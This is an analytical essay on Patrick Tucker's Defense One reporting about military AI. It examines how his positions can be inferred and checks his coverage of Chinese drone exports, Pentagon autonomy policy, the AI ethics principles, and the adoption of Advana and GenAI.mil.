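# Themes and positions in Patrick Tucker's reporting on military AI

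## Who Patrick Tucker is and how to find a reporter's positions

Patrick Tucker is the science and technology editor of Defense One, a US trade publication on defence, and has covered the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) there for more than a decade. Four themes recur in this coverage: competition with China, the gap between what the Pentagon announces and what its staff use, the reliability of AI systems and the trust people place in them, and how the Pentagon's practice compares with its ethics principles. Tucker works mostly as a news reporter, and news reporters seldom state their opinions, so readers have to infer what Tucker thinks. Some kinds of evidence are much better than others for doing this.

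### From futurism to defence

Before Defense One, Tucker spent nine years as deputy editor of The Futurist, a magazine about the future of technology and society. According to the biography in GLOBSEC US Foundation's *Patrick Tucker*, he was also director of communications for the World Future Society, a non-profit, and has a master's degree in writing from Johns Hopkins University. By July 2014, when he was a guest on The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2014), Tucker was technology editor of Defense One and still editor-at-large of The Futurist.

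His book *The Naked Future* came out the same year. In it, Tucker argued that individuals' behaviour becomes predictable because phones, payment cards and sensors constantly take measurements and send them elsewhere, a process called telemetry. In Tucker and Myers's *The Naked Future*, the transcript of a 2014 talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, he gives the example of John Krumm, a Microsoft researcher who used GPS recordings to predict where people would be 80 weeks later with better than 80 per cent accuracy. Tucker told the audience that this predictive ability "is a superpower" if you have it, but that you live in a surveillance state if someone else does. He saw no way back to a world with less data, so he wanted people to demand access to their own data and press for laws protecting it.

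Thong Nguyen of the International Peace Institute asked why individuals should come out ahead of governments and corporations, which have far more money and data. Tucker conceded that his answer was "somewhat of an article of faith". He expected start-ups to sell people useful versions of their own data, and thought large institutions could not use data without also exposing it to leaks. Nguyen also reviewed the book in *New Book Looks Beyond Big Data Into a Naked Future* (The Global Observatory, 2014), calling its central claim bold but not airtight. He asked what the old regimes in Egypt, Tunisia and Libya would have done with a method for predicting the Arab Spring.

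Tucker had partly conceded that point at the talk. He told another questioner that much of the hope in the book assumed a democracy that can hold its government to account, and he named China as the most likely setting for a predictive-policing nightmare. He speaks in the first person throughout, so the talk is unusually direct evidence of his opinions. But it is twelve years old and concerns phones, shopping and policing, with almost nothing about weapons.

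### Defense One and its readers

Atlantic Media launched Defense One in mid-2013 as a digital-only publication. Its publisher told the trade site Digiday that the quality of an audience sometimes matters more than its size (*Atlantic Media takes a page from Quartz with Defense One*). Defense One now belongs to GovExec, which describes itself as a sales and marketing intelligence company for government leaders and contractors (GovExec, 2026). In *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023), GovExec put traffic at well over a million page views a month, largely from leaders in defence and national security. The traffic figure may be inflated, since it comes from promotional material that ends with a pitch to sponsors, but the description of the readers is easier to believe. The page for one of Tucker's recent videos includes a sponsored item about the arms maker L3Harris among its news links, titled "America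 can't afford to slow its defense buildup".

Defense One was among eight newsrooms that won an integrity award in 2026 for their response to new Pentagon rules on media access. The award is some evidence that the publication doesn't go easy on the Pentagon despite having such backers.

GovExec's other titles also carry many of Tucker's articles. Nextgov/FCW covers technology in government agencies, and Washington Technology serves companies that sell to them. Nextgov/FCW's archive page, *Patrick Tucker*, files a piece on how AI may worsen human judgment under "Artificial Intelligence", while Washington Technology's archive page, also titled *Patrick Tucker*, files the same piece under "Companies". Anyone counting Tucker's articles, or citations to them, has to treat these copies as one article.

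Tucker writes several kinds of articles. Many are plain news, such as the report that the military was getting its own version of ChatGPT. Others are analysis, such as a 2024 article on whether giant AI models are squeezing out the small ones that troops need. Some focus on what commanders and officials tell him or say in public, including the head of US Special Operations Command on adding AI "at every level" and, in an interview, Estonia's defence acquisition chief on drones that could strike inside Russia. He also writes exclusives based on insider accounts and articles about academic studies.

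Some of Tucker's work is in events and video. GovExec's *Defense One Announces Promotions Across Editorial Team* (2023) names Tucker as the head of Genius Machines, a quarterly event series on military AI. A video series about how the United States and NATO are bringing robots to the front line began in November 2026 with a trailer, Tucker's *Defense One Futures (2min Trailer)* (2026), followed three days later by the first episode, Tucker's *Defense One Futures* (2026).

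### Inferring a position from a news report

The best evidence of a reporter's position in a news article is an own-voice sentence, one that the reporter asserts without attributing it to anyone. If Tucker writes that a policy has a gap and doesn't attribute the claim to an official or expert, Tucker is vouching for it. Most own-voice sentences only state facts, such as the length of a six-page document, and don't show what the reporter thinks. The useful ones contain a judgment, often in a single adverb.

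Choice and framing of stories come next. A reporter who returns to the same problem for years presumably thinks it matters, and the context he gives for an announcement shows what he thinks readers should weigh it against. But editors also assign stories, some stories have to be covered because of events in the news, and others run because they suit the readership. Twelve of the twenty articles in the Nextgov/FCW archive have AI in the headline or summary. Defense One's *Patrick Tucker* has an older list of twenty, from 2024, in which five do and three more concern autonomous drones or robots. The lists alone don't show whether Tucker's interests shifted as the technology spread or the editors of a technology publication picked the technology stories.

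Quoted sources are the weakest evidence of a reporter's positions, because reporters often quote people they disagree with. A quotation shows that someone said something and that Tucker thought it worth printing. Only a pattern shows more, such as the same kind of critic getting the last word in article after article.

Headlines belong in none of these classes, because either Tucker or an editor may have written any given one. Kevin Baron, then executive editor, recalled in GovExec's anniversary piece that the staff supplied the headline "Destroy the Islamic State Now" for an opinion article by the retired general John Allen. The practice seems to vary for news reporters. GovExec's *Air Force and Space Force Staff Reporter* (2025), a job advertisement for Defense One, lists writing headlines among occasional production duties. Editors can also change sentences in the body, and some articles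 carry several bylines, so their own-voice judgments belong to Tucker only in part.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) shows how to identify a judgment in Tucker's own voice. The article reports on a strategy document that the Pentagon released that January. Tucker observes that commanders might interpret human control of weapons in different ways, then writes that this is "exactly the sort of discrepancy" the department's "conspicuously absent" ethics principles are meant to address. The sentence would be close to neutral without "conspicuously", which presents the omission as a fault. Because Tucker doesn't attribute this criticism to anyone else, it is good evidence of his own position.

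Further down, he notes that the strategy arrives while Russia and China are speeding up their own adoption of AI, "but also when public trust in AI is collapsing" in the United States. He is again writing in his own voice, but he presents both points as fact. The framing lies in pairing them, since competition with rivals is the familiar argument for moving fast and Tucker sets a domestic reason for caution beside it. This supports a milder conclusion, that he thinks readers should have both in mind.

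The third sentence quotes the Pentagon's statement in the strategy that diversity programmes and "social ideology have no place in the DoW" (the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department). A careless tally of the article's opinions would attribute to Tucker the views of the officials he is criticising.

The headline's phrase "Ethics are out" suggests that the Pentagon abolished something. In the article itself, Tucker says only that the document doesn't mention ethical use, expresses suspicion of "responsible AI", and does not explicitly rescind the older preference for human control.

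### The policy terms

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the full definition, which includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they need no further input to pick a target and attack it. The definition depends on what the weapon can do by itself and does not mention AI.

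The 2012 definition used "a human operator" where the current one uses "an operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) treats the two as the same. Governments had no agreed definition, and *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that the international debate widely used the American one.

The definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from three again before the weapon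 reaches the field. Some are exempt from that review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects, not people. The policy also does not cover cyber operations or unarmed vehicles, and Human Rights Watch points out that it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown armed drones.

Campaigners and many governments want a different standard, "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but it generally means that a person must keep real control over what a weapon attacks. This can require more than judgment. For example, a commander might decide, on good information, to release a weapon that will hunt for tanks in a valley for an hour. The commander has exercised judgment over the use of force, but it is unclear whether anyone controls what the weapon then hits. Human Rights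 Watch wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. According to the International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, the United States, China and Russia are among the countries that have resisted calls for a binding agreement at talks held since 2014.

Tucker blurs the two standards in the January 2026 article, where he refers to the Pentagon's "long-stated preference for meaningful human control." The directive's phrase is about appropriate judgment. The slip is common, and it shows why a statement in Tucker's own voice can be evidence of how he understands the policy, but the policy itself has to be taken from the official text.

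The AI ethics principles date from a memorandum that the defense secretary issued on 21 February 2020. Stratton and Kehrt, in a 2023 investigation for the military-news outlet The War Horse, describe them as the Pentagon's first. There are five, and the directive repeats them with their official meanings:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for the AI they develop and use.
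- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand how the technology works and how its makers built it, with methods and data sources that others can audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses.
- Governable: people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

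Several of these leave a lot to interpretation (the word "appropriate" appears again under the first). The last two come closest to something an engineer could test.

Much of Tucker's recent reporting concerns large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal portal through which its staff can use commercial versions of these models. Directive 3000.09 has little bearing on the portal because it exempts systems that are not weapons, and a chatbot that summarises reports or drafts a plan is not a weapon. The wording of the 2020 principles is broader and covers the department's "AI capabilities" in general, including chatbots.

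## Officials' statements about China and Russia, and their use in arms-control debates

Some of Tucker's articles rest almost entirely on one official's public remarks. These are the easiest to check, because the Pentagon often publishes a transcript. One example is "SecDef: China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast", published in Defense One on 5 November 2019. It reports a speech that Mark Esper, then defense secretary, gave that day at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defense. Esper's claim in the speech was weaker than the article's headline.

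### What Esper said and what Ziyan advertised

The Pentagon's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, shows that Esper made the claim in two sentences. He first said that the Chinese government was already exporting some of its most advanced military drones to the Middle East and was preparing to export stealth drones. He added that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including the ability to carry out lethal strikes. He didn't describe the government's exports as autonomous, say where the manufacturers' drones were going, or name a company or model.

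Tucker's opening sentence combines the two, saying that China is exporting drones to the Middle East that it advertises as having lethal autonomy. His next sentence leaves out the caveat that this is how China advertises them, and says that a senior defence official had "acknowledged" for the first time that China sells "drones capable of taking life with little or no human oversight". "Acknowledged" implies that the claim is true, and usually that the speaker would rather not admit it, but Esper was repeating a sales claim that suited his argument. The sentence is in Tucker's own voice, which is some evidence that he took the sales claim at face value, although he filed the story on the day of the speech and may just have been writing quickly. The headline is even further from the transcript, but an editor may have written it.

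Tucker himself added the example of a killer robot, the Blowfish A3, made by the Chinese company Ziyan. He describes it as essentially a helicopter drone with a machine gun, and quotes the company's claim that it "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including "targeted precision strikes". It is unclear from this wording whether the drone picks its own targets. A drone that flies itself to a target an operator has chosen, and then fires, would fit Ziyan's description without being an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

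Tucker's source for the sales was Greg Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, published in February 2019 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Allen quotes the same sentence from Ziyan's website, but about a different model, the Blowfish A2. (Ziyan may have used the same text for both.) Tucker repeats Allen's report that Ziyan was negotiating with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, but leaves out his statement that Ziyan had already sold the A2 to the United Arab Emirates, which supports the headline much better. Genty-Boudry's *MAKS 2019* (2019) provides further evidence of Emirati purchases. It reports that a Ziyan spokesperson at a Moscow air show that year said the military version of the A3 should be starting its deployment with Emirati forces. The claim that armed Ziyan drones were going to the Middle East is therefore reasonably well supported, though the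 evidence that they were autonomous comes from the company's marketing.

Tucker also joined two claims elsewhere in the article. He reports that Zeng Yi, an executive at the Chinese arms maker NORINCO, forecast battlefields with "no people fighting" as early as 2025. In Allen's account of the speech, Zeng gave no date for that and made a much smaller prediction for 2025, that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace. Even that prediction looks wrong. In February 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a briefing for members of Congress, described such weapons as "not yet in widespread development".

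Esper and Allen are also probably not independent sources. Esper's sentence about advanced drones now and stealth drones later closely follows one in Allen's paper. Both men also quote the same remark by Xi Jinping and mention the same cheap, long-range robot submarines. By November Allen was head of strategy and communications at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so Esper's speechwriters probably knew the paper. If they used it, Tucker was checking Esper's claim against its own source. Allen also wrote that many drones of that generation were mainly remote-controlled, a qualification that does not appear in Tucker's article.

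### The same speech in two other trade publications

Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* handled the claim more carefully. Its opening sentence says Chinese companies are offering drones "that they claim" can carry out lethal strikes autonomously. The article notes that Esper clearly stressed the word "advertised" and interprets this as at least some scepticism. It also cautions against dismissing the claim completely, for the technical reason that a drone that fires at anything roughly the size and temperature of a person is far easier to build than one that can tell a civilian from a fighter.

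FlightGlobal, which covers aviation, opens more bluntly than Tucker, stating that China is exporting drones to the Middle East that "are capable of launching autonomous attacks". It doesn't mention advertising until it quotes Esper. It later says that it is not clear which drone Esper meant, and names the Blowfish A2 only as one that other media had highlighted. Tucker also presents the Blowfish as an example ("for instance"), but he doesn't tell readers that Esper never mentioned it, and later writers wrongly reported that Esper had.

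Breaking Defense also points out that the United States, like most major powers, had opposed a broad international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Tucker leaves this out, but mentions that an advisory board had just proposed AI principles for the US military and that Esper applauded them. A reader of his article would see China selling killer robots while the United States wrote ethics rules, the same contrast Esper drew.

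### What an official can prove about a rival

A defense secretary's statement about China is good evidence of what the US government wants people to believe. It can also be evidence about China itself, because a defense secretary reads intelligence that reporters can't see. But Esper didn't claim to be relying on intelligence here. He said that manufacturers advertise autonomy. Anyone could confirm that from Ziyan's website, but this would only prove that the advertisement existed. Showing that a Blowfish can find and attack a target by itself would require testing one, examining its software or documenting its use in combat.

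Both Ziyan and Esper had reasons to exaggerate. Ziyan was trying to sell drones. Esper used the speech to ask Congress for predictable funding and technology companies for help, and he told the audience not to dismiss American warnings about China as "scaremongering". These motives don't make the statement false, but officials are more credible when they say things against their own interests. Esper made an admission of that kind in the discussion afterwards, when he called the Pentagon's purchasing system slow and blamed a risk-averse culture. Tucker didn't report it in this article, though slow adoption later became one of his main subjects.

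### China's and Russia's positions at the UN

Whether the Blowfish counts as a killer robot also depends on the definition. China proposed one in a position paper it submitted in April 2018 to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, quotes the paper at length in *Emerging Military Technologies* (2024). China's definition requires at least five features. The weapon must be lethal, operate without human control for its entire task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that can be switched off therefore doesn't meet the definition, even if it chooses its own targets.

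Allen calls the definition "bizarrely narrow". A weapon that kills indiscriminately is already illegal under the laws of war, so a ban on weapons with all five features would change almost nothing. Allen argues that China got favourable publicity for supporting such a ban while continuing to develop military AI. But he doesn't conclude that Chinese worries about an arms race are fake. One official told him privately of a fear that AI would make states more willing to attack each other because fewer soldiers would be at risk. Allen also notes that countries have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

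American accounts of the Chinese position have changed. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) reports that China supported a ban on using such weapons but not on developing them. The 2025 edition reports that China would ban "unacceptable" weapons, which have the five features, but not "acceptable" ones. On either account, China could sell the Blowfish without breaking any of its commitments.

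The United States wouldn't be breaking a ban either if it built a similar weapon, although Sayler notes that it is not known to have any. China also wouldn't have been the first country to export one. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts already count Israel's Harpy as an autonomous weapon. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds something to attack, and its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous. Israel has reportedly sold it to five countries, including China. Pakistan, reportedly a prospective buyer of the Blowfish, is among the states that want a pre-emptive ban.

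Russia opposes a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. Its delegation argues that they could hit military targets more accurately and strike fewer civilians by mistake, and that there is no proper legal precedent for banning an entire class of weapons in advance. The American delegation makes much the same humanitarian argument and adds that existing law is sufficient. Russia's proposed definition of autonomous weapons leaves out "ordnance", which might exempt loitering munitions.

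Statements by Russian officials need the same caution as Esper's. Vladimir Putin has said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", but Sayler judged in 2024 that Russia lagged well behind the United States and China in AI, and cited a ranking that put it 22nd in AI publications. Russia's statements at the UN matter whatever the state of its technology, because the talks work by consensus and Russia, China or the United States can block an agreement. The talks have made some progress on wording. In November 2024 the expert group provisionally agreed on a description close to the American definition, covering weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks.

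### The race with China

In his speech, Esper repeatedly described AI as a race. He told the conference that the first nation to harness AI would have a decisive battlefield advantage for many years, and said, "We have to get there first." In the discussion he compared AI to the space race. Tucker's 2019 article presented China as a seller of dangerous weapons and a surveillance state, but it used none of these lines and left out Esper's conclusion about what the United States had to do. These omissions are evidence against reading the article as simple advocacy for an arms race.

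China is rarely prominent in Tucker's more recent work. Of the twenty headlines and summaries on his Nextgov page, one names China and none names Russia. The page probably underrepresents his foreign coverage, given its readership, but the difference is still large. The item that names China is a 2026 analysis of President Trump's technology strategy and what it means for "deterring China", among other things. Its summary credits the strategy with encouraging innovation but says it "also has a glaring omission", which it doesn't name. "Glaring" is a judgment, but an editor may have written it, as with headlines.

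According to a Royal Australian Air Force reading note on what appears to be the same strategy, critics argue that the strategy's focus on large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, may limit other approaches, make the military less flexible and strengthen China's competitive position. They share the goal of competing with China but think the strategy is a poor way to do it. In 2025 Tucker had reported on a related idea, that the Pentagon's future may lie with smaller language models, perhaps small enough to run on a laptop.

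The collapse of public trust in AI, which Tucker raised in the January 2026 article, also complicates the idea of a race. Trust matters much more in a race to use AI than in a race to invent it, because people tend not to rely on systems they distrust.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and is now at the Center for a New American Security, argues for the second view. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said the United States and China are competing over which military can change its organisation enough to use AI well. In past military revolutions, he says, "what matters most is not actually getting the technology first" but working out what to do with it, as armies had to with tanks. This directly contradicts Esper. Scharre also rejects the idea that the two countries are in an arms race in spending, since AI makes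 up only about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He says the United States is ahead in chips and talent, and that its main weakness is bureaucratic inertia.

The published budget figures fit Scharre's point about spending. Sayler puts unclassified Pentagon investment in AI at about $1.8 billion for the 2024 fiscal year. That is about 0.2 per cent of the whole Pentagon budget, which Weissman and Wooten (2024) give as $886 billion in *A.I. Joe*, a report for the consumer-rights group Public Citizen. A small share doesn't rule out a race, however, because the unclassified figure had roughly tripled since 2016 and private companies pay for much of the research that militaries then adopt. Scharre himself fears a race in speed. If one side lets machines make decisions faster than people can, the other may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines' decisions are worse.

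Much of Tucker's reporting fits the adoption view better than it fits Esper's. For example, the summary of his article on US Special Operations Command attributes the command's fast progress with AI to the ability of smaller organisations to "harness disruptive tech". Tucker doesn't have to share Scharre's theory to write such stories, since a technology editor at a defence publication would cover them anyway.

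### Who cited the story, and for what

Few policy documents can be shown to rely on these articles. Two cite the 2019 article under Tucker's name, and neither is a submission to the UN talks. One is Sayler's 2024 report for Congress, which cites the article in a footnote to a sentence about Chinese manufacturers that "have advertised" weapons able to select and engage targets autonomously. Sayler kept the caveat that these are advertised claims and strengthened it by adding that it is unclear whether they are accurate. But Sayler made two errors. The report credits the Ziyan example to Esper, when it was Tucker's. It also takes the phrase about selecting and engaging targets from the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, while Esper spoke only of "full autonomy" and Ziyan of missions performed "autonomously".

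The Congressional Research Service's 2021 briefing on the UN talks, which Sayler also wrote, has a similar sentence without a footnote. In it, Esper "has noted" that Ziyan advertised a fully autonomous system, the Blowfish A3, "which it has reportedly exported to the Middle East". The combination of Esper, the A3 and the Middle East very probably comes from Tucker's article, since the transcript doesn't mention the drone. By February 2025 the briefing no longer included that sentence, though it still included the one about the Harpy. The service gave no reason for the deletion, so it doesn't prove that anyone had found the claim wrong.

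The other document that names Tucker is an essay in the Marine Corps Gazette by a Marine captain, Holden (2022), which won first place in a military writing competition. Holden cites Tucker's article, along with a book by Christian Brose, for the statement that Chinese manufacturers "have advertised" systems like the Blowfish A3. Holden then treats the threat as real, writing that "These systems are coming to a battlefield near you". The essay concludes that the Marines should develop their own lethal autonomous weapons to replace air support that China could keep out of range in a Pacific war. Tucker doesn't argue for this in the article, and Holden doesn't suggest that he does.

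Some retellings weakened or dropped the caveat. Argentina's defence university, UNDEF, reposted the article with a Spanish summary, *China exporta sistemas autónomos letales*, which states as fact that the Blowfish A3 can acquire targets and carry out lethal actions without human supervision. Asia Times kept "advertises" and credited Tucker for the claim that this was a first for a senior defence official. It also borrowed several paragraphs from Breaking Defense, but left out the remark that Esper had stressed the word "advertised".

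In *A.I. Joe*, Weissman and Wooten use Defense One's reporting for the opposite purpose to Holden's. They quote Tara Murphy Dougherty, chief executive of the defence data firm Govini, who told Defense One that "China is outpacing the United States by innovation measures". They don't name the reporter, so they may not be citing Tucker. They present the quotation as an example of what they call "playing the China card", in which companies that sell military AI point to China to win more funding. A count of citations wouldn't distinguish this from using the quotation as evidence of China's lead. The report calls for a treaty against autonomous weapons and no increase in Pentagon spending on AI.

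## Documents and insiders: how the Pentagon adopts AI and applies its ethics principles

In 2019 Esper admitted that the Pentagon buys technology slowly. Many of Tucker's later articles are about that slowness. His sources for them are internal memos and people who work with the systems, whom he often doesn't name.

### The data goal and Advana

The strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 was the Pentagon's third in four years on speeding up AI. Tucker wrote in Defense One that it had much in common with the Biden administration's 2023 version, which also pushed commercial models. The new one is more specific and sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including one to try out new ways of using AI in combat and one to "turn intel into weapons in hours not years". Hegseth also ordered every part of the department to make its data centrally available for AI. Tucker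 calls this a "four-year goal", apparently because the department had been pursuing it for that long.

The department already had a platform for pooling data, called Advana, whose history Tucker tells in Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025). The Pentagon's comptroller launched Advana in 2021 to track spending, and within a year troops were using it to help deliver munitions to Ukraine. By 2023 it had more users and data than it could comfortably handle. In June 2024 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had taken it over, paused development to strengthen it. The office decided to split Advana into two connected parts, one for urgent military needs and one for business records, and planned a ten-year, $15 billion contract to bring in more companies.

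In 2025 the new administration cut consultants and civilian staff. The upgrades to Advana slipped, and in July the department put the big contract on hold. Tucker writes in his own voice that the cuts "hit the effort to modernize Advana hard". He explains that a company could buy a replacement but the Pentagon can't, because staff have to check the security of software, hardware and even data. One source told him that adding a single data source can take months.

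### What unnamed officials can establish

Most of the evidence for the Advana story comes from current and former officials whom Tucker doesn't name. Such officials are good witnesses to events in their own office, such as a missed deadline or a colleague's departure. They are less reliable about what caused those events, particularly when they have just lost staff and would naturally blame the cuts. Readers also can't tell whether four unnamed officials gave independent accounts or had discussed the story with each other.

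Tucker quotes an unnamed person who said that any staff reductions came from "normal contract transitions", an objection to the reason given for the losses more than to the losses themselves. He also quotes a Pentagon statement that called claims of dysfunction "unfounded", but the quoted part contains no staffing figures.

Tucker's figure for staff turnover needs care. An official guessed that it was "close to what, 60 percent?", and Tucker later states as fact that the office lost "nearly 60 percent of its workers". He may have had a better source, but he doesn't mention one.

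A later document supports the officials' claim that Advana needed rebuilding, though it doesn't show how much of the delay the cuts caused. On 9 January 2026, the date of the AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the department to separate Advana's financial data from a new War Data Platform for warfighting and intelligence. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, attributes the order to growing technical complexity. The office had chosen a similar split 19 months earlier.

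### The Pacific pilot and Special Operations Command

The War Data Platform reappears in a more hopeful article from July 2026, Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI*. The Pentagon's AI office said that by May the platform was drawing on about 4,000 data sources from more than 55 organisations. But troops in the Pacific are often far from any data centre and have poor connections, so they can't use tools that depend on the cloud.

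Bala Selvam, the former Marine in the headline, became chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific in early 2025. He found commanders buying software that didn't match their tasks, and many told him they used "the AI" without saying what for. He took away their computers and made them work from whiteboards. He gave back each tool, starting with a spreadsheet and a slide, only when someone could say what they needed it for. He and Amazon Web Services (AWS) then planned small computing clusters that could run AI near the fighting.

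This is a good account of why adoption is hard, but the evidence that the pilot has worked is thin. The people quoted were speaking at an AWS conference, and AWS wants to sell the Pentagon more services. Tucker does tell readers that it already makes billions from these sales. He doesn't say how many troops use the new clusters, which he still calls "proposed". He writes that some of the new workflows have "already been used" in the war with Iran, but the official he quotes in support was talking about the War Data Platform. He also gives no source for the statement that China moves data "83 percent as quickly", which he uses to explain the hurry.

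Tucker's clearest example of fast adoption is US Special Operations Command. In Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says* (2026), he reports Senate testimony by its commander, Admiral Frank Bradley. Tucker's own explanation is that small and nimble groups "derive greater return on their AI investments" than established ones. He contrasts the command with the US Navy, which has aircraft carriers to maintain and plans to spend $6 billion on 70 uncrewed vessels.

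The explanation is plausible, but Tucker doesn't have much evidence for it. He relies partly on the rising market value of small defence start-ups, which measures what investors expect more than what soldiers use. His one example of a tool is Maven, which analyses video and other data. Here he describes it as belonging to Air Force Special Operations Command, but in the Advana article he had listed it among the programmes of the Pentagon's central AI office. If the earlier description is right, a large organisation built Maven and a smaller one found it useful. Bradley's enthusiasm may also have limits. A later Washington Examiner article is headlined *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military*.

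### ChatGPT's arrival and the usage figures

GenAI.mil, the chatbot portal, is a stronger counterexample because there are numbers for it. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would follow. Tucker reported its arrival on 31 August in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), nearly two months after the "early July" that an OpenAI official had predicted. A former official told him the preparation was "arduous". One agency builds a separate computing environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

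Tucker wrote that morning that the Pentagon had not announced a formal deployment of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which Hegseth had promised in January. The department announced the deployment the same day, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Both chatbots handle sensitive but unclassified information. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Tucker they don't want to use the portal's models for combat, so its success is weak evidence about AI on the battlefield.

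The Air Force Research Laboratory launched an earlier chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024 and closed it in December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The February figure for the GenAI.mil portal comes from DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*.

| Tool | Date | Users | Source |
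|---|---|---|---|
| Advana | Within months of its 2021 launch | About 20,000 | Defense One |
| Advana | 2023 | More than 72,000 | Defense One |
| NIPRGPT | First three months, from June 2024 | 80,000 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| NIPRGPT | By its closure in December 2025 | 700,000 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| GenAI.mil | February 2026 | More than 1 million | DefenseScoop |
| GenAI.mil | 31 August 2026 | 1.7 million | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

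More than half of the department's 3 million staff had therefore used GenAI.mil within nine months. OpenAI's February announcement described it as "used by 3 million" people, which would be the whole workforce. Some of the early growth probably came from NIPRGPT users who had to switch. Hegseth had also ordered everyone to log in, and staff saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", which led some to suspect a hack. The user count includes people who logged in once to comply and never used it again.

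The most useful comparison between DefenseScoop's reporting and Tucker's is about how well AI performs. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports what two officials told a conference that November. Paul Damchik, a technical adviser in Army intelligence, said automated target recognition had "really earned its place" by relieving analysts of slow manual work. But he said automated intelligence analysis was continually overpromised and "doesn't exist today". He said AI can search and query data faster but can't replace an analyst's judgment. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, said AI was most useful for taking over low-value work, for example in personnel and logistics.

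Tucker mostly writes about delays in getting tools to people, but Damchik complains about tools they already have. Better data platforms or faster security checks wouldn't necessarily fix the problems he describes. His criticism deserves some weight because his own department is promoting the technology.

### The ethics principles and "any lawful use"

Tucker has covered the ethics principles since before the Pentagon adopted them. His 2019 article on Chinese drones mentioned an advisory board's proposal for the principles and Esper's praise for it. By January 2026, he was writing about the principles' absence from the new strategy.

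Hegseth addressed the strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) to senior leaders and the commanders who run US operations. He gave the undersecretary for research and engineering 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier can't forbid a use that the law allows.

Tucker interprets this as lowering a standard. He argues that the Pentagon used to want "meaningful human control" over autonomy in war, but now requires only that a use of AI meet the legal test for force in general. Hegseth didn't rescind the older standard, so commanders might each interpret it differently or ignore it.

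But the standard in the Department of Defense directive is "appropriate levels of human judgment", so commanders have no official text in which to interpret "meaningful" or "control". The clause also governs what suppliers may prohibit, and doesn't by itself change what the Pentagon prohibits its own staff from doing. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon still has to follow the directive. (Tucker isn't alone in mixing the terms. OpenAI's head of government sales promised "meaningful human judgment" when ChatGPT joined the portal.)

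Tucker's concern still holds if "meaningful" is corrected to "appropriate", which is at least as vague. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clarify the term. Tucker doesn't mention a sharper conflict between the directive and Hegseth's 2026 memorandum. According to a Department of War summary, the directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the ethics principles and the department's Responsible AI strategy. The memorandum has a section on "Responsible AI" headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It is unclear from the two documents how much of the earlier requirement Hegseth still wants.

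Restating the principles might not help much, since the one on responsibility relies on the same vague word, "appropriate". The requirement that people can switch a system off is more useful. The omission probably matters most for AI that isn't a weapon, which the directive doesn't cover, such as a chatbot that helps plan a raid.

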